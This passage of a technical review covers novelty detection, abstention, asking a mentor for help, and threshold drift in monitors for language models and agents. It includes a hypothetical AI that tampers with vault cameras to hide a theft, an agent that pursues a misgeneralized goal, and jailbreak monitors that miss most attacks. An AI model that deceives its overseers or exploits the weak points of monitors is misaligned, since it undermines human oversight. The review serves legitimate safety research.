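Adaptive conformal inference needs the correct answer for every input. *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback* (Vishwakarma, Lin and Vinayak, 2024) presents a detector that needs less feedback. Its "false positives" are novel inputs that the detector accepts, which this report calls misses. The usual threshold accepts 95% of familiar inputs but doesn't control the miss rate. The paper cites miss rates of 60% to 96% on OpenOOD, a standard collection of image tests.

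At first their system flags everything. An expert labels every flagged input, and a random share p of the accepted ones, as familiar or novel. The system uses these labels to estimate the miss rate at each possible threshold. In the experiments p was 20%, so each novel input found among the accepted ones counted five times, to represent the four others that nobody checked. The system adds a margin for sampling error to each estimate, then picks the threshold that flags the fewest inputs while keeping the total at or below the target, such as 5%.

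If the inputs are independent draws from a fixed mixture of familiar and novel data, the miss rate very probably stays at or below the target at all times after a short initial period. The right threshold depends only on the novel inputs, so it stays the same if novel inputs become more common or if only the familiar inputs change.

The formula for the proven margin implies that people must label roughly 17,000 novel inputs before the system can accept anything, assuming 1,000 candidate thresholds and the 20% failure probability that Vishwakarma and colleagues allowed. If a fifth of the inputs are novel, people must label roughly the first 85,000. The experiments therefore used a smaller margin, with constants tuned by simulation, that requires only about 330 novel inputs. The system kept misses at or below 5% on the benchmark images with this smaller margin, but those results do not test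 the proven guarantee.

Even the best threshold can leave people with a lot of labeling. In one simulation, the scores of familiar and novel inputs followed two overlapping bell curves, and a fifth of the inputs were novel. With these scores, a threshold that misses 5% of the novel inputs also flags about 11% of the familiar ones. People would have to label the flagged inputs and the randomly checked ones, together about 42% of all inputs, for as long as the system ran.

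*Adaptive Scoring and Thresholding with Human Feedback for Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yamada, Vishwakarma and Vinayak, 2025) also uses the labels to improve the score. Whenever people have found enough new examples of novelty, the system trains a new score function on them and then uses the earlier method to set a safe threshold for it. This produced fewer false alarms at the same limit on misses.

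Neither guarantee covers drift in the novel inputs. If a new kind of novelty arrives that looks more familiar than the old kind, the old labels make the threshold seem safer than it is. Both papers therefore use only recent labels, such as those from the last 5,000 inputs, and test this in simulations where the novelty changes abruptly. A shorter window drops old examples sooner but contains fewer examples. If 5% of inputs are novel, a window of 5,000 contains only about 250 novel ones. That is too few even for the smaller margin, so the system would have to flag everything.

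### Late and missing labels

A hospital may learn only months later whether a diagnosis was right. Wang and Simeone (2026), in *Capacity-Constrained Delayed Feedback for Online Conformal Risk Control*, show that for a rule much like adaptive conformal inference, a delay of up to d inputs adds (d + 1)/T to the limit on the average error over T inputs. A delay of 500 adds five percentage points when T = 10,000. The effect of a delay also depends on the rule's design. El Halabi and Brandt (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback*, analyse a version that, for a delay of ten steps, amounts to ten separate sequences, each updated only from its own errors. Each sequence gets a tenth of the updates, so the limit rises from 1.9 percentage points to 19. With a single shared threshold, the same delay would add only about 0.1 points.

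These limits apply to the long-run average. During the delay, the system keeps using a threshold that reflects older conditions. El Halabi and Brandt argue that the harm depends on how long past errors remain informative. A ten-step delay matters more when conditions change every few steps than when they last for hundreds.

Following up every case may also be impossible. Wang and Simeone consider a clinic that can track only K pending cases at once. Their method follows a random selection of cases and gives extra weight to the outcomes it receives, to make up for those it loses. The average error still converges to the target, though more slowly. The K needed to roughly match the convergence rate of following every case grows only with the logarithm of T/d, where d is the longest delay. If T is 100 times d, about five cases at a time are enough.

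The labels must also be representative. If people examine only flagged inputs, they never find a miss, and the recorded miss rate is zero however many novel inputs get through. Vishwakarma and colleagues use random checks to prevent this. The timing of labels can cause a similar bias. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026), which monitors errors with a betting test, proves that late labels preserve its guarantee if the delay does not depend on the outcome. Medical follow-up may well violate this condition, because patients who get worse tend to come back sooner.

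### Learning to say "I don't know"

All of these methods learn from errors after they happen, so they are unsuitable when a single error is unacceptable. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) defines a stricter kind of learning. An adversary chooses each input, and the learner must either answer accurately or output "I don't know" and then receive the correct answer. If any answer is inaccurate, the whole run fails, and the chance of failure must be small. The number of "I don't know" outputs must also have a fixed limit.

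Their example is a bar with n regular customers. One of them starts a fight whenever he is present, unless a second customer is there to keep the peace. The owner wants to predict fights without knowing who these two are. There are n(n − 1) possible pairs, and the learner keeps a list of those that fit every outcome so far. If all the remaining pairs imply the same prediction, the learner makes it. Otherwise it abstains, and the outcome then eliminates at least one pair. With ten customers, the learner abstains at most 89 times and never makes a mistake, whatever order the groups arrive in. A learner that only memorised outcomes might have to see all 1,024 possible groups.

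The learner needs no assumption about the distribution of inputs, but its list must include the true rule. If every rule on the list assumes one troublemaker and there are two, the learner could confidently give wrong predictions. Never making a mistake can also require a great many abstentions. For rules of the form "A and B and C" over n yes-or-no features, a learner that may guess makes at most n + 1 mistakes, while one that may not guess can need on the order of 2^(n/2) abstentions. For 40 features, that is 41 mistakes against about a million abstentions. *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions* (2010) therefore studied learners that may make a limited number of mistakes in order to abstain less often.

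### Asking a mentor

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) studied errors that nobody can undo. In each of T rounds, an agent sees an input and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it what to do. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and the product of these probabilities is the chance of avoiding it altogether. The agent's regret is the mentor's chance minus its own. Avoiding catastrophe altogether is far more demanding than keeping the average error low, because an agent with a 0.1% risk per round has only about a 0.005% chance of surviving 10,000 rounds.

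The agent never observes the risks, so it needs a way to apply the mentor's advice to new inputs. Plaut and colleagues assume "local generalization", which means that if the agent copies what the mentor did on another input, the added risk is at most a constant L times the distance between the two inputs.

This assumption is not enough by itself. Suppose inputs are spread evenly over a line divided into 10,000 sections, and in each section one of two actions is perfectly safe. The mentor knows which action is safe, but advice about one section doesn't help the agent in the others. An agent that asks 1,000 times must guess in at least 9,000 sections and will be wrong in about half of them. With L = 1, the average risk of catastrophe from a wrong action is only 1 in 40,000. But over a million rounds, the agent has about one chance in 77,000 of avoiding catastrophe, while the mentor is certain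 to avoid it. Plaut and colleagues prove that if any agent's rate of asking falls to zero, its regret approaches 1 in the worst case.

The problem becomes solvable if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. A finite VC dimension is enough if no small region of inputs becomes too probable. For arbitrary inputs, Plaut and colleagues prove that a finite Littlestone dimension, a stricter measure of complexity, is enough, and they leave open whether a finite VC dimension would be. The agent keeps a weighted collection of policies from the class. It consults the mentor at random times and reduces the weight of policies that disagree with the mentor, which keeps mistakes rare. One of these policies proposes an action. The agent takes that action unless the nearest input on which the mentor is known to have taken it is too far away, in which case the agent asks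 for help. This distance rule limits the harm from each mistake.

With n-dimensional inputs, the regret shrinks at least as fast as T^(−1/(2n+1)) and the rate of asking at least as fast as T^(−1/(4n+2)), ignoring constants and logarithms. So the agent eventually becomes almost as safe as the mentor and almost never asks. But halving the bound on the rate of asking takes 64 times as many rounds when the inputs have one dimension, and about four trillion times as many when they have ten.

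In that model, the agent's actions don't affect which safe options remain later. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) removes this restriction. Its agent can enter situations it can never leave, and nobody resets it. The paper compares the agent's total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point, so falling into a trap the mentor would have avoided counts against the agent in every later round. The average loss per round and the rate of asking still go to zero, but the paper describes the bounds as "only barely sublinear" in high dimensions.

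Both algorithms need an accurate measure of how far a new input is from earlier ones. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge in the later paper that this is like requiring a perfect novelty detector, which nobody has. If a dangerous input looks close to a safe one, the agent acts without asking for help. An agent that has learned a mistaken goal does the same if nothing looks unfamiliar. Feedback from a mentor therefore removes the need for unchanged data only if the agent can already recognise when it needs help.

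### Abstaining with nobody to ask

A mentor may be unavailable or too slow. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) replaces the mentor with the agent's own experience. In each round, the agent either follows an existing policy or abstains. Abstaining yields a reward of 0, while acting yields at most 1 and can lose any amount. The reward for acting changes gradually with the input and is positive at a known central point that represents familiar conditions.

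The agent always abstains on inputs farther than ln T from this point, which is about 9 units for T = 10,000. It divides the region within that distance into small cubes and acts in each one until the evidence shows that acting there is harmful. Gradual change limits how bad these experiments can be. If the inputs are i.i.d., the average loss compared with the best possible choices goes to zero as T grows.

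Caution is necessary because an agent that always acts in the first round can have an infinite expected loss if extreme inputs are common enough. But if every input is far from familiar conditions, the agent has no safe way to find out whether acting would help, and no algorithm can make the average loss approach zero. The agent learns nothing by abstaining about what would have happened if it had acted, so it could abstain forever on inputs it would have handled well. The positive result also depends on the i.i.d. assumption, and Liaw and Plaut leave changing inputs to future work.

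### Whether the fallback is safe

Liaw and Plaut assume that doing nothing is always harmless, and the other models assume that the mentor answers before anything happens, but neither assumption holds for a car on a motorway. At 120 km/h, it travels about 170 metres in the five seconds that a distracted driver might need to take over. Stopping in the lane could cause a crash, and a surgical robot that freezes halfway through an operation may injure the patient. In such cases the system has to compare the risk of acting with the risk of stopping. If a wrong action would do 100 units of harm and stopping would do 5, stopping is better only when the chance of a wrong action is above 5%, and a novelty score does not give that chance.

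A fallback also has to work in the conditions that trigger it. Engineers may have shown that pulling over is safe on ordinary roads, but the detector will trigger it on flooded roads or in an unfamiliar kind of tunnel, where pulling over may be dangerous. Past data are then no better evidence about the fallback than about the model. A fallback that depends less on the surroundings, such as slowing down early while other options remain, is easier to justify.

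Human reviewers can run out of capacity when they are needed most. If a shift raises the scores of familiar cases by one standard deviation, the false-alarm rate rises from 5% to 26%, and reviewers who used to receive 500 false alarms a day receive 2,600. They must then rush or let cases wait, and a delay in reading a scan can delay treatment, just as a wrong diagnosis can.

### Whether the mentor is right

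The theorems about asking for help compare the agent with its mentor, so they guarantee little if the mentor is unsafe. A mentor with a 0.01% risk of causing a catastrophe per round has a 63% chance of causing one within 10,000 rounds, and an agent with no regret has the same chance. Plaut and colleagues say that high-stakes systems should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better to avoid applications that lack one.

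Adaptive conformal inference depends on its labels in the same way, because it controls the recorded error rate. If 2% of the labels are wrong, a recorded error rate of 5% could mean a true rate from 3% to 7%. A small, steady share of wrong labels is tolerable, but experts are most likely to mislabel inputs that are new to them as well as to the system. The first radiologists to see a new disease may take it for a familiar one. The system would then record its mistakes as correct answers and would not adjust the threshold to correct them.

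## The view that novelty is the wrong thing to detect

A novelty detector with a perfectly calibrated threshold can still flag the wrong inputs. A model may handle an unfamiliar input well, as when it reads a road sign correctly in unusually bright light, and the flag then wastes a reviewer's time. The model may also get a familiar-looking input wrong, and the detector then misses the error. On this view, novel inputs and unsafe inputs are different sets, so the detector should look for something other than novelty, such as the model's errors or a change in the reasons for its outputs.

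### Detecting errors instead

*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) defines a model's scope as the set of inputs that the model answers correctly. An ideal monitor accepts every input in the scope and rejects all others. Each model has its own scope, so a retrained model needs a new monitor.

Novelty depends only on the data, but Guérin and colleagues argue that its boundary is vague. When they brightened CIFAR-10 images in three steps, a classifier's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, then 55%, then 38%. It is arbitrary to pick one of these steps as the point where the images become novel. It is usually clear whether the classifier named the right object, although it may not be when an image is badly damaged.

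To find out how much the choice of target matters, they simulated a perfect novelty detector, using the true labels to flag every novel image and accept every familiar one. They ran 54 tests, covering three image collections, nine kinds of novelty for each collection, and two networks. In at least half of the 18 tests with unknown classes, the perfect detector missed more than 7% of the classifier's errors, all of them on familiar images. In the tests with covariate shift or adversarial changes, it missed a larger share and also rejected many altered images that the classifier got right.

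Even a perfect novelty detector misses a larger share of a classifier's errors when novel inputs are rare. Suppose a classifier gets 5% of familiar inputs wrong and every novel input wrong. Among 10,000 familiar and 10,000 novel inputs, the detector catches 10,000 of the 10,500 errors, or 95%. With only 100 novel inputs, it catches 100 of 600, or 17%.

Guérin and colleagues also compared six real monitors and found that their ranking depended on whether the target was novelty or errors. The monitor that caught the most errors was not clearly the most cautious about novelty. It draws a box around the network's internal features for the training images and rejects any image whose features fall outside. One of their networks got 127 of its 50,000 training images wrong, and these images made the box larger. Leaving such images out raised the average share of errors caught from 75% to 77%, while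 the share of flags that were justified stayed at 68%.

They did not study how to choose a threshold. For the five monitors that needed one, they used the threshold that best balanced catching errors against avoiding needless flags. An engineer can find that threshold only with labelled examples of the errors.

### What distance and uncertainty measure

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that many novelty detectors do not measure novelty. These detectors start from a classifier trained only to tell familiar classes apart. Some measure how far an input's features, usually the numbers in the network's last layer before the output, are from those of the training images. Others measure how unsure the classifier is about which familiar class to choose.

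Distance-based detection fails when the classifier was not trained to learn the features that would set a novel input apart. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. That task does not require distinguishing cats from dogs, so the network's features for the two animals overlapped heavily. A standard distance score had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance.

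Li and colleagues estimated how much of this no distance score could fix by training a linear classifier on the features of both familiar and novel images, although a real detector never has the novel images to train on. Even this classifier could not fully separate ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, from photographs of other classes. They call the remaining error irreducible, though a more flexible classifier might do better with the same features. Irrelevant features reduced performance further. Keeping only the most useful directions in the feature space, chosen with knowledge of the novel images, raised the AUROC by more than 10 points on average. But directions chosen for one kind of novelty made the detector worse at others, so engineers cannot choose them in advance.

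Uncertainty can be high on familiar inputs and low on novel ones. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, so more than one class is correct and the classifier's uncertainty is appropriate. Uncertainty scores separated these photographs from novel ones with an AUROC of only about 0.6. The classifier was as confident on pictures of striped textures, which Li and colleagues used as novel inputs, as it was on familiar photographs. Across 14 networks, with thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images, common uncertainty scores missed more than 60% of the novel ones on average.

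Some of these failures matter less if the aim is to catch errors. A flag on a photograph with several objects is a false alarm for a novelty detector, but it may still be useful, because an unsure classifier is more likely to be wrong. In another test, a language model had learned to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and uncertainty scores missed more than 95% of the examples from SNLI, an outside dataset. SNLI has the same task with different sentences, so accepting its examples does no harm where the model answers correctly. The dogs are a more serious problem because the network has no class for them and gets every one wrong, so a dog that it confidently labels a cat is a failure for an error detector too.

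### Larger models and density estimates

Larger networks trained on more data learn more features, which helps, but slowly. The largest network that Li and colleagues tested was trained on images from across the internet, yet it still had more than 5% irreducible error on the ImageNet test. The best practical score had an even higher error.

Methods that treat disagreement among plausible models as a sign of novelty can get worse with more data. As familiar examples accumulate, fewer models fit them all, so the disagreement fades. With unlimited familiar data it would vanish, even though novel inputs would still exist.

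Training on examples of novelty mostly helps with similar novelty. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of a third class for everything else. The network put bottles and cans in the third class but often failed to put hamsters and mice there. Another common method trains a network to give low-confidence predictions on a collection of outliers. This improved detection on most tests but cut accuracy by more than 10% on altered images of familiar classes, which the network should have handled.

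A density model estimates p(x), which measures how common an input is among familiar data. The probability that an input is novel depends instead on the ratio

p(x | novel) / p(x),

and familiar data contain no information about the numerator. Li and colleagues give an example with familiar data centred on 0 and novel data centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A density model that fits the familiar data perfectly ranks inputs by their distance from 0, which gives an AUROC of about 0.86. A very bad model, centred far below 0, ranks inputs from left to right and reaches 0.92, the highest possible value. If the novel data were centred on −2 instead, the accurate model would still have 0.86, but the bad one would fall to 0.08. A better density model is therefore not always a better detector, and nobody can choose a helpful distortion without knowing what the novelty will be.

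### The moved coin

An agent can also act competently in a new situation but pursue the wrong goal, which is called goal misgeneralization. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) attributes this to ambiguity, since two goals can produce the same behaviour in training and different behaviour elsewhere. In a well-known example from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), an agent was trained on the video game CoinRun to reach a coin that was always at the far right end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the end of the level.

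Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, tested whether detectors would flag the moved coin in time for the agent to ask for help. The helper was a second agent that had trained with moved coins. They tried five measures of the first agent's uncertainty about its next action, as well as Deep-SVDD, a novelty detector that fits a tight sphere around the training data and scores new inputs by their distance from its centre.

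Across 1,000 levels, the agent collected more coins with every method than it did alone. But the uncertainty measures mostly triggered requests at the right-hand wall, after the agent had passed the coin. Deep-SVDD worked best on the agent's internal features. It then triggered requests throughout the level, but Trinh and colleagues found no correlation between these requests and the appearance of the coin. Asking at random moments worked much better than the uncertainty measures and about as well as Deep-SVDD.

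To find out why, Trinh and colleagues trained two controllers to decide when to ask for help, using levels where the coin had been moved. The controller that saw the screen asked 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The other, which saw only the agent's internal features, asked 6.1% of the time with the coin present and 13.4% without it, mostly near ledges. They concluded that the agent's features do not represent the coin at all. The agent could earn the reward in training just by running to the right, so it never had to learn what a coin was, much as the image classifier never had to learn how cats differ from dogs.

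The pattern also appears outside CoinRun. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) compared 23 methods for deciding when to hand over control in 19 environments, including games and simulated robot tasks. No method was best in more than three environments. Simple uncertainty scores clearly beat Deep-SVDD in ten, and handing over control at random beat more sophisticated methods in several.

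Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* describes a newer version of the CoinRun study, by Czempin and colleagues (2026), in which the helper keeps control for the rest of the level once the agent has asked for help. Deep-SVDD and an ensemble of models did no better than deciding at random, at the start of each level, whether to hand over control. One of the two best methods asked for help when the agent's most probable action had a low probability, and the other asked with a fixed probability at every step.

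The second method works like a soft time limit. With a 1% chance of asking for help at each step, the agent asks in about 40% of levels that last 50 steps and 87% of those that last 200. An agent that finds the coin finishes early, while one that has run past it keeps playing and eventually gets help. Plaut points out that this succeeds only because reaching the wall does no harm in CoinRun. If the wrong goal were dangerous, a rule based on elapsed time would often act too late. Plaut and colleagues' theorems about asking for help assume that the agent can tell how far a situation is from earlier ones, which these detectors could not do for the moved coin.

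Newer detectors do well on more ordinary anomalies. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports an average AUROC of 0.958 across six environments for a detector that models how an agent's actions change its surroundings. A moved coin may be hard for such a detector to detect, because the agent's running and jumping have the same effects as before.

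### Familiar outputs with unfamiliar reasons

Anyone watching CoinRun can see that the agent has missed the coin. A failure is harder to detect when the output looks right to people as well. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on the theory of AI alignment, describes an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault watched by cameras. In training, the cameras show the diamond because it is there. Later, the system might choose a plan that places a picture of the diamond in front of each camera while a thief takes the real one. The images look the same as before, so neither a novelty detector nor a human reviewer could detect the theft from the images alone.

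ARC's founder, Paul Christiano, described its proposed solution, mechanistic anomaly detection, in 2022. Engineers start with trusted cases and look for an explanation of how the model's internal computation leads it to predict that the cameras will show the diamond. For each new case, they check whether the same explanation accounts for the prediction. If the prediction depends on a different mechanism, they flag the case, even if the images look ordinary. They don't need to anticipate the picture trick or know what the new mechanism is.

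Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested a simpler form of the idea that replaces the explanation with statistics of a network's internal activity. They trained two language models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, to answer questions correctly when the prompt contained one of 16 "Alice" names and to follow a faulty rule of thumb when it contained one of 16 "Bob" names. The detectors learned from easy questions with four of the Alice names. They then had to distinguish the two groups on hard questions with 12 other names from each group.

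The best detector that learned only from trusted examples had an average AUROC of 0.852 on Mistral and 0.762 on Llama. The best detectors that could also use unlabelled test inputs reached 0.936 and 0.791. On addition, subtraction and multiplication, the best detectors separated the groups perfectly for both models. On questions about a text's sentiment, the average AUROC across detectors was close to chance for both models, even though the choice of name strongly affected the answers.

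The vault problem most resembles the questions where correct reasoning and the faulty rule give the same answer for different reasons. On these questions, the best Mistral detector had an AUROC of 0.926, compared with 0.964 on questions where the answers differ. This is encouraging, but the detectors may have been partly responding to the names. Detection mostly became harder when Johnston and colleagues replaced a single Alice and Bob with the larger groups.

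An AUROC also doesn't specify an operating point. If the scores followed two bell curves of equal width, a threshold with a 5% false-alarm rate would miss about 57% of the anomalies at an AUROC of 0.852 and about 31% at 0.936. Johnston and colleagues conclude that the method may be useful where little is at stake but needs to improve before anyone relies on it in high-stakes settings.

### Harmless changes also bring new reasons

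A former ARC researcher has objected that harmless novelty also produces new reasons. Suppose every thief in training came through the door, and one now comes through the roof. The system closes a hatch it never had to use before, and the diamond stays where it is. The cameras show the diamond partly because the hatch closed. That reason is new, so a strict detector flags the case even though the diamond is safe. A more lenient detector could ignore such reasons, but it would need a way to distinguish the hatch from the picture in front of the camera.

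The proposed answer relies on sensor tampering being fragile. A plan that fools every camera, motion sensor and scale at once must get many details right, so a small change to it would probably make the sensors disagree. If the diamond is really there, the sensors agree because they all respond to it, and small changes to the plan are less likely to disturb that agreement. A detector could therefore vary a plan slightly and flag it if the model predicts that the sensors would stop agreeing.

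However, some tampering could survive many small changes to the plan, such as taking over the one computer that collects all the readings or replacing the diamond with a good glass copy. A capable system might even prefer such a plan because it is more likely to work. Honest plans can also be fragile. If the hatch closes a second late, the thief may get in and break half the sensors, which then disagree with the rest. Engineers would also have to decide how much to vary the plans and how much disagreement justifies a flag. They could not settle either choice using the trusted cases, because those cases contain no tampering.

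### The threshold for a new target

Detecting errors instead of novelty leaves the same calibration problem. An engineer can calibrate an error detector on inputs the model answered correctly, and the conformal theorem then limits the share of correct answers the detector flags. But the limit holds only if correctly answered inputs in deployment score like those in the calibration set. In brighter light, a classifier may still name most objects correctly but with less confidence, so the detector flags more correct answers than the engineer intended.

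Even if an error detector's rates stay constant, the answers it accepts become less reliable as the classifier's accuracy falls. Suppose the detector always catches 90% of errors and flags 5% of correct answers. At the classifier's original accuracy of 94%, about 0.7% of the accepted answers are wrong. At the second step of added brightness, accuracy is 55% and the share of accepted answers that are wrong rises to 7.9%.

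A detector of unfamiliar reasons uses trusted cases as its reference data, and these can become outdated too. In the tests on quirky models, the trusted questions were easy and the test questions were hard. If harder questions raise the scores of both groups equally, the AUROC stays the same, but a threshold set on the easy questions produces many more false alarms. Both kinds of detector learn from past data, so adding another detector to check them leads to the same regress as before.

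An error detector has an advantage when reliable feedback is available. Engineers can often learn from outcomes whether an answer was wrong and correct the threshold against the quantity they care about, whereas the definition of novelty is partly a convention. In the vault example, they have no such feedback if the only evidence about the diamond comes from cameras that the system may have fooled.

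## How far thresholds drift in practice

Abstention depends on unchanged data, but this matters little if thresholds seldom drift. The total variation bound allows a large rise in the false-alarm rate but does not show how often one occurs. Four studies published between September and November 2026 measured thresholds on language-model monitors after the users, the tasks or the model had changed. Most of these monitors are built to detect harmful prompts or unsafe actions rather than novelty, but engineers set their thresholds in the same way, on examples they believe to be harmless. A false alarm here is a flag on a harmless input.

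### Ranking quality and the operating point

Researchers usually judge a monitor by its AUROC, which measures only ranking, but an operator depends on its operating point.

If a software update added 1 to every score, the AUROC would stay the same because the order of the scores would not change, but many more harmless inputs would exceed the threshold.

The AUROC also averages over every possible threshold, including many that no operator would use. If all harmful prompts get the same score and 94% of harmless prompts score lower, the AUROC is 0.94. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the threshold is above the harmful prompts' score and the monitor catches none of them, while at 7% it catches them all.

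Tehabsim and colleagues found a very similar case. On the chat model Llama 2, a detector scored an AUROC of 0.942 on one family of jailbreak prompts. It caught 11.4% of those prompts at a false-alarm rate of 5.4%, and all of them at 7.6%.

### From curated prompts to real users

Tehabsim and colleagues tested five detectors on each of four chat models with seven or eight billion parameters, for 20 combinations. Four of the detectors read the model's internal activity, and the fifth measures how improbable the prompt's text is. The researchers set each threshold to give a 5% false-alarm rate on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. They then applied it to 500 harmless prompts each from ToxicChat and WildChat, two collections of real users' messages to chatbots.

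Their main detector, MTK, follows a prompt through the model's layers and compares it at each layer with stored harmless and malicious prompts. It flags paths that are unusual for harmless prompts, so it is close to a novelty detector. On new Dolly prompts, its false-alarm rate stayed near 5%. On ToxicChat, the rate was 11.6% for Llama 3, 27.2% for Mistral and between those figures for the other two models. On WildChat, 19 of the 20 combinations exceeded 5%, though one reached only 5.2%. The remaining combination had a rate of 1.6%, but it caught only 3.7% of attacks at the same threshold.

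An unlucky calibration sample does not explain most of these results. With only 200 prompts, it could plausibly raise the true false-alarm rate to about 9%, but most combinations exceeded that on ToxicChat. A larger Dolly sample would probably not have helped much, because equally small samples of ToxicChat prompts gave MTK thresholds with fewer false alarms. Thresholds also carried over better between the two collections of user messages than from Dolly to either of them.

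The design of two of the detectors may be part of the cause. MTK and one other detector also use Dolly prompts as reference examples, so new Dolly prompts closely resemble those examples and get low scores. This is similar to the mistake of calibrating on training data.

These results support the view that a detector has the same problem as the model, since the threshold failed when harmless prompts came from a different source. However, an operator with access to user messages could calibrate on those rather than on a curated collection. When Tehabsim and colleagues calibrated MTK on ToxicChat instead, its false-alarm rate on new ToxicChat prompts was between 3.2% and 5.4%.

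Recalibration also lowered detection rates, because some of the earlier detection had depended on the excess false alarms. Across twelve families of jailbreak prompts, MTK's average detection rate fell from 96.5% to 57.0% on Llama 2 and from 93.3% to 74.2% on Llama 3. On Llama 3, it caught only 0.2% of one family despite an AUROC of 0.918. In 11 of the 16 combinations that used internal activity, the detector caught less than 20% of at least one sizeable family despite an AUROC of at least 0.85 on that family. With a stricter false-alarm limit of 1%, none of these combinations caught more than 41.6% of attacks on average.

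Labelled user prompts restored the false-alarm rate, but no threshold could give both few false alarms and good detection, which qualifies the view that outside feedback keeps a threshold valid. The study is limited as evidence about deployment because ToxicChat and WildChat only approximate the traffic of any particular service, and because an automatic system labelled the WildChat prompts as harmless. If that system mislabelled harmful prompts, some apparent false alarms were correct detections, although removing prompts with obvious signs of a jailbreak changed the results little.

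### Many chances to raise an alarm

A false-alarm rate is measured per unit, such as a step, a request or a whole task. Suppose a monitor checks every step of an AI agent's work and flags 5% of harmless steps. A harmless ten-step task avoids an alarm only if all ten steps pass. If the steps are independent, this happens 0.95¹⁰, or 59.9%, of the time, so the monitor raises a false alarm in 40.1% of these tasks. The figure is 22.6% for five steps and 64.2% for twenty.

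Steps in the same task are rarely independent. The rate per task stays at 5% if the alarms always occur together in the same few tasks, but rises to 50% if no two alarms fall in the same task. Gao (2026) therefore argues in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* that a rate per step cannot determine the rate per task, however much data engineers collect about single steps. If they calibrate on the highest score in each complete task instead, the budget applies to tasks, whatever the dependence between steps.

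Running several detectors on the same action also raises the total alarm rate above the budget set for each one. In *Agentic Commerce Bench* (2026), a test of fraud detection for agents that spend money, seven detectors, each with a 10% budget, together sent 47% of cases to review. If the detectors had been independent, they would have sent 52%, so their alarms overlapped only a little. *Agentic Commerce Bench* instead set one threshold on the combined score.

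A long prompt can also give a monitor many chances to raise an alarm. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) studies probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, built to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The researchers chose thresholds on short prompts and then tested the probes on harmless prompts that averaged more than 900,000 tokens, or word fragments. One design adds up the highest values it finds anywhere in the prompt, so each extra token can raise the score but never lower it. It flagged 1.1% of short harmless prompts from programmers and 82% of the long ones.

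A design that averages over the whole prompt flagged no long harmless prompts but missed 88% of long harmful ones, probably because a short harmful request hardly affects the average. The design that Kramár and colleagues selected averages over ten tokens at a time and keeps the highest average. It flagged 1.2% of the long harmless prompts and missed 3% of the harmful ones. Engineers can therefore prevent some drift by choosing a score that a foreseeable change will barely affect.

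### Monitors for agents

Gao's experiments calibrated thresholds on whole cases, which prevents false alarms from accumulating over steps, but one of the thresholds still failed. The test used AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that use tools such as messaging and banking software. The monitors predicted whether an agent built on a seven-billion-parameter model was about to do something unsafe. Each case consisted of up to ten attempts at the same task, and it counted as a false alarm if the monitor flagged any of the safe attempts.

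Gao set the thresholds on 100 calibration cases, aiming for 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate would be at most 10%. On 75 test cases, a monitor that read internal activity raised false alarms in 14 (18.7%), and a version that also used the visible text did so in 15 (20.0%). If the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution, the chance of 14 or more false alarms would have been only 0.17%. The agent, the monitor's code and the threshold were unchanged, so the likely cause is a difference between the tasks. This again supports the view that the detector, like the model it monitors, can become unreliable when the data change.

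At the 5% setting, false alarms stayed within the budget but the monitors detected almost nothing. One version had an AUROC of 0.92 and caught none of the 38 cases that contained an unsafe attempt. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the AUROC compares single attempts while the detection rate counts cases, but someone who knew only the AUROC would have expected a useful monitor.

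In another setting, where the agent used customer-management software in a web browser, Gao had too few cases to set a threshold. The monitor's AUROC was 0.87, but Gao had only 23 independent safe cases for calibration. Reaching the required confidence took at least 29 with a 10% false-alarm budget and 59 with a 5% budget. The monitor therefore had no finite threshold and never raised an alarm. Gao treats this as a failure to calibrate, not as a false-alarm rate of zero. The shortage is a practical objection to the views that rely on batches of deployment inputs or on outside feedback, because both need many cases from the new conditions.

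The thresholds stayed valid in Gao's two other settings. A probe for high-stakes requests flagged 2.0% of ordinary requests, against an allowed 10%, and a probe that predicts whether a model will refuse a request had a false-alarm rate of 8.7%. Some requests in the refusal test had also appeared in training, but the false-alarm rate on the rest was 6.4%. Thresholds therefore don't always drift, at least when the test data resemble the calibration data as closely as they did here.

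The AgentDojo result is also limited to a single model and a small number of cases, and it depends on counting ten attempts together. When Gao recalibrated for one attempt per case, the monitor that used both sources of information flagged 4 of 34 safe cases (11.8%), which is well within the range of chance. Gao describes the four settings as case studies that cannot show how often monitors fail in general.

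### When the model under the monitor changes

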